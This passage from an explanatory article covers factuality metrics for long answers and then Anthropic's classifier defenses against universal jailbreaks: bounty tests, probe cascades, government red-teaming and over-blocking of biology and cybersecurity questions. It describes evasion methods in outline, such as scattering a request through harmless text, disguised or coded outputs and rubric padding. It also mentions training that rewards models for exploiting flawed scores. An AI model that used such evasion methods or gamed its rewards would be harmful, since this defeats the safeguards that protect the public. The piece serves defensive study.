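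Zhao and colleagues compared automated verdicts on individual facts with the majority human verdict. FActScore, which checks each fact against a single Wikipedia page, agreed with the human majority on 70% of facts, SAFE on 84.5%, and their own method on 89.3%. Their method tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search only if that fails. They attribute its gain over SAFE to the fuller context in Wikipedia articles and to the repetitive, distracting results from SAFE's five searches. Wang and colleagues also found that more evidence can hurt. When they gave a simplified version of their checker 20 search results instead of 10, it caught 11% of unsupported sentences, down from 16%.

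### Newer checkers and training

Later systems search more selectively or combine steps. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single agent to split an answer into claims, rate its confidence in each, and search only for groups that include a claim it is unsure of. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a model to split an answer and check its claims in one pass. GPT-4o did poorly when prompted to do the same job, and found no checkable claims in about 29% of cases.

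OpenAI used LongFact's prompts to test GPT-5 in 2025, but replaced the original checker with its o3 model, which listed the relevant claims and checked them in batches of ten with a web browser. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used a similar grader that agreed with human raters 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the raters had. This closely resembles the SAFE result, and Marcus's question remains open here too, because OpenAI did not say how expert its raters were.

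Developers can also use these scores to train models, which can reward a model for exploiting the scores' flaws. Amatya and colleagues retrained one base model with five published methods for improving factuality, including Huang and Chen's. Apart from two results on long answers, none of the methods significantly improved on the original model. Changing the evidence source, K or the model that judged the facts affected the scores more than any training method did.

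Some of the measured precision came from true but irrelevant statements. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. SAFE's relevance check is meant to catch such statements, but Song and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues dropped it from their own checkers because it also removed relevant facts. Zhao and colleagues had seen no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined, so the check may matter most for models trained to score well.

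## Blocking universal jailbreaks with classifiers

SAFE gives a model credit for true, detailed statements. But truth and detail make instructions for a chemical weapon dangerous, so developers train models to refuse such requests. A jailbreak can often get around that training. At Anthropic, Wei worked on a second line of defense, in which separate classifiers check Claude's inputs and outputs and stop any exchange that looks harmful.

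The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's 2025 paper defines a universal jailbreak as one prompting strategy that reliably gets past a model's safeguards and draws out detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. The domain here is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A novice trying to build one would need correct help at many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use.

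The researchers illustrated this with a simple model of a process with *N* consecutive steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and needs one at every step, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Their own version also gives some credit for partial answers. They offered it only as an illustration, since real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and an attacker could retry failed steps.

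### From written rules to a classifier

A Constitutional Classifier is a model that flags harmful content, trained on synthetic data generated from written rules. The researchers built the 2025 classifiers in five steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution," a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A model without safety training wrote questions covering each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
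3. They multiplied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. This is called data augmentation.
4. A model invented further attacks, which they added to the data.
5. They fine-tuned two classifiers on the result, together with ordinary harmless text to reduce false positives (harmless requests or answers that a safeguard blocks).

As with the synthetic data used to reduce sycophancy, nobody has to label each example. If a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules, generate new data and retrain the classifiers.

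The input classifier reads the user's prompt and can block it before Claude answers. It also looks for attempts to agree on a code with Claude, because a coded answer might get past the output classifier. The output classifier reads only the answer, as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the first four tokens score 0.03, 0.08, 0.35 and 0.71. The system stops the answer at the fourth token, even if the fifth would have scored below the threshold.

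Training has to reflect this, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. Let *z*ₜ be the classifier's raw score at token *t*, and σ the function that turns a raw score into a probability. During training, the prediction at token *t* is

pₜ = (1 − ω) σ(zₜ) + ω · max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

and the classifier learns to match it to the label of the whole answer. The weight ω starts at 0, so at first every token counts separately, which keeps training stable. It rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through. From then on only the highest score so far counts, as it does in real use, and one false alarm spoils the prediction for the rest of a harmless answer.

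### The bounty test

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying outsiders to find security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom were active, to try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak could earn up to $15,000, and payments totaled $95,000. The researchers conservatively estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, but they warned that it might be too high because it relied on participants' own reports.

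The researchers used a language model to grade each answer against a rubric, a list of points that a full answer would contain. They drew up each rubric from the answers of a model without safety training. A jailbroken answer counted as a success if it scored at least half that model's average.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six even with all of their reports combined. One report seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

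Rubric grading was easy to exploit. Some participants submitted very long answers that earned points through volume, much as a high K in F1@K can reward padding. Others reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. The researchers therefore believed that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. If so, the test somewhat overstates what the attackers achieved.

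A rerun of a random tenth of the participants' prompts supports this. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them. The rate was about 14% with safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

The prototype that outsiders struggled to break in the bounty test was far too strict to use. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

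### A usable version and a public challenge

The researchers then built a different system to guard a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This system had smaller classifiers, a much longer list of harmless content, recalibrated thresholds, and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with computer-generated jailbreaks, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training data.

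The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% rate was so high partly because the researchers had discarded any prompt that failed against a model without safety training. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

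The paper's two best-known results therefore come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the impractical one, while the practical one was tested only with automated attacks.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, a public challenge let anyone try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Its chart shows all 339 passing the first question, which suggests that the count leaves out anyone who failed it.

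No one passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It judged another borderline because the entrant had to feed in parts of one answer and adapt the prompt for several questions. Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first entrant to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

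Anthropic considered the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in practice it could investigate users who kept triggering them and patch the weaknesses. Both points are fair, although a well-funded group might include an expert who could judge the answers without a grader.

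The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal itself. In his view, a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. The results partly support him. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, two of the four winners passed all eight levels with several separate jailbreaks. They got detailed answers to every question, just as the winner with the universal jailbreak did. A universal jailbreak takes less work to repeat, but an attacker who collects enough partial ones may not need it.

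### The 2026 system

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes two weaknesses that further testing had exposed. An attacker could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through harmless text. An attacker could also have Claude disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt, which the output classifier didn't see.

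Such disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but only 32.3% under one of these attacks and 49% under another. The wide gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt as Claude writes. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training. But it was larger than the old output classifier, and running it on every token made the whole defense use 50% more compute.

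To reduce the cost, they arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A cheap first stage checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a better second stage, which makes the decision. The first stage can afford many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the first stage costs about 1/3. With 10% of traffic going on to the second stage, the total is

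1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or about 77%, so any large further reduction had to come from the first stage.

The researchers used linear probes to detect harmful content. While Claude writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, which uses Google's open Gemma models, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

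A simple probe is jumpy, and one odd token can trigger a false alarm. The researchers therefore averaged its scores over 16 tokens in training. They also changed how much each token counts. An answer that turns harmful halfway through carries the label "harmful" from its first word, which would teach the probe to distrust innocent openings. In the new method, the error at token *t* has the weight

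wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, τ controls how sharply the weights differ, and the sum runs over all the scored tokens. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can call an innocent opening innocent without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight.

On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless science questions more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The decision on those exchanges uses a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

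The researchers ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. Red teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that succeeds on more than five of eight questions with answers at half detail, but no attack that succeeded on all eight.

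| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

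The final system clearly saves a lot of compute, but it reduces refusals less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Its own newer version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. If the final system were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would turn up one vulnerability or none about half the time. Together, the newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate, which suggests an improvement. This comparison is also rough, because the researchers changed the rewards and half of the questions during testing.

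A bounty also tests a system only against the people who take part. No participant found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Wei is one of seven equal first authors on the 2025 paper. Anthropic credits him with helping to design the synthetic-data pipelines, and names him among the six people who led classifier training and the five who led the experiments and analysis. He shares first authorship of the 2026 paper with Hoagy Cunningham. Anthropic credits Wei with leading that paper's work on exchange classifiers and the two-stage cascade, and with helping with supervision. Cunningham led the method and evaluation for the probes, and Mrinank Sharma wrote most of the text.

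### Official tests and over-blocking

Government testers have broken these defenses more than once. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks, including one that an automated system had refined from a weaker attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company used these findings to improve its filters. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

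Attacks have nevertheless become much harder. For some kinds of harmful request, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, though it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies said the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He credited engineering work on safeguards, since more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak.

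In 2026 the bigger complaint was over-blocking. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, released that June, the request goes to the weaker Opus 5 instead. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. According to The Next Web, Claude's restrictions also blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

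That August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then generated new data and retrained it, as the 2025 method was designed to allow. Fallbacks to Opus 5 on biology questions fell by about 85%. This doesn't prove that the classifier became more accurate, since a looser threshold would also reduce fallbacks, but Anthropic said it had checked that harmful content still generally triggered it. Fable 5 continued to hand over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists still couldn't use it for much of their work. The earlier system's 0.05% flag rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a newer one will block its users, because that depends on what the developer chooses to block as well as on how accurately the classifier applies that choice.

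Programmers had similar complaints about the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among AI models, said the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, some users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says the cybersecurity classifiers would still block some harmless uses as a precaution, and that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

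New classifiers can quickly block a known jailbreak. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a classifier added to Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls in over 99% of cases. The developers already knew about this technique, so the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one.

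*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. This is somewhat reassuring, but because the search covered only the human side of the conversations, it could have missed the kind of disguised request that led Anthropic to build exchange classifiers.

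Anthropic has since added another layer, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. Like a probe, this takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A 1% rate would be a problem for a system that blocks answers, but these assessments help decide which conversations people should review. The percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count any misuse that both missed. The method has been in use since June and has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The company has also used it to improve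 its other classifiers.
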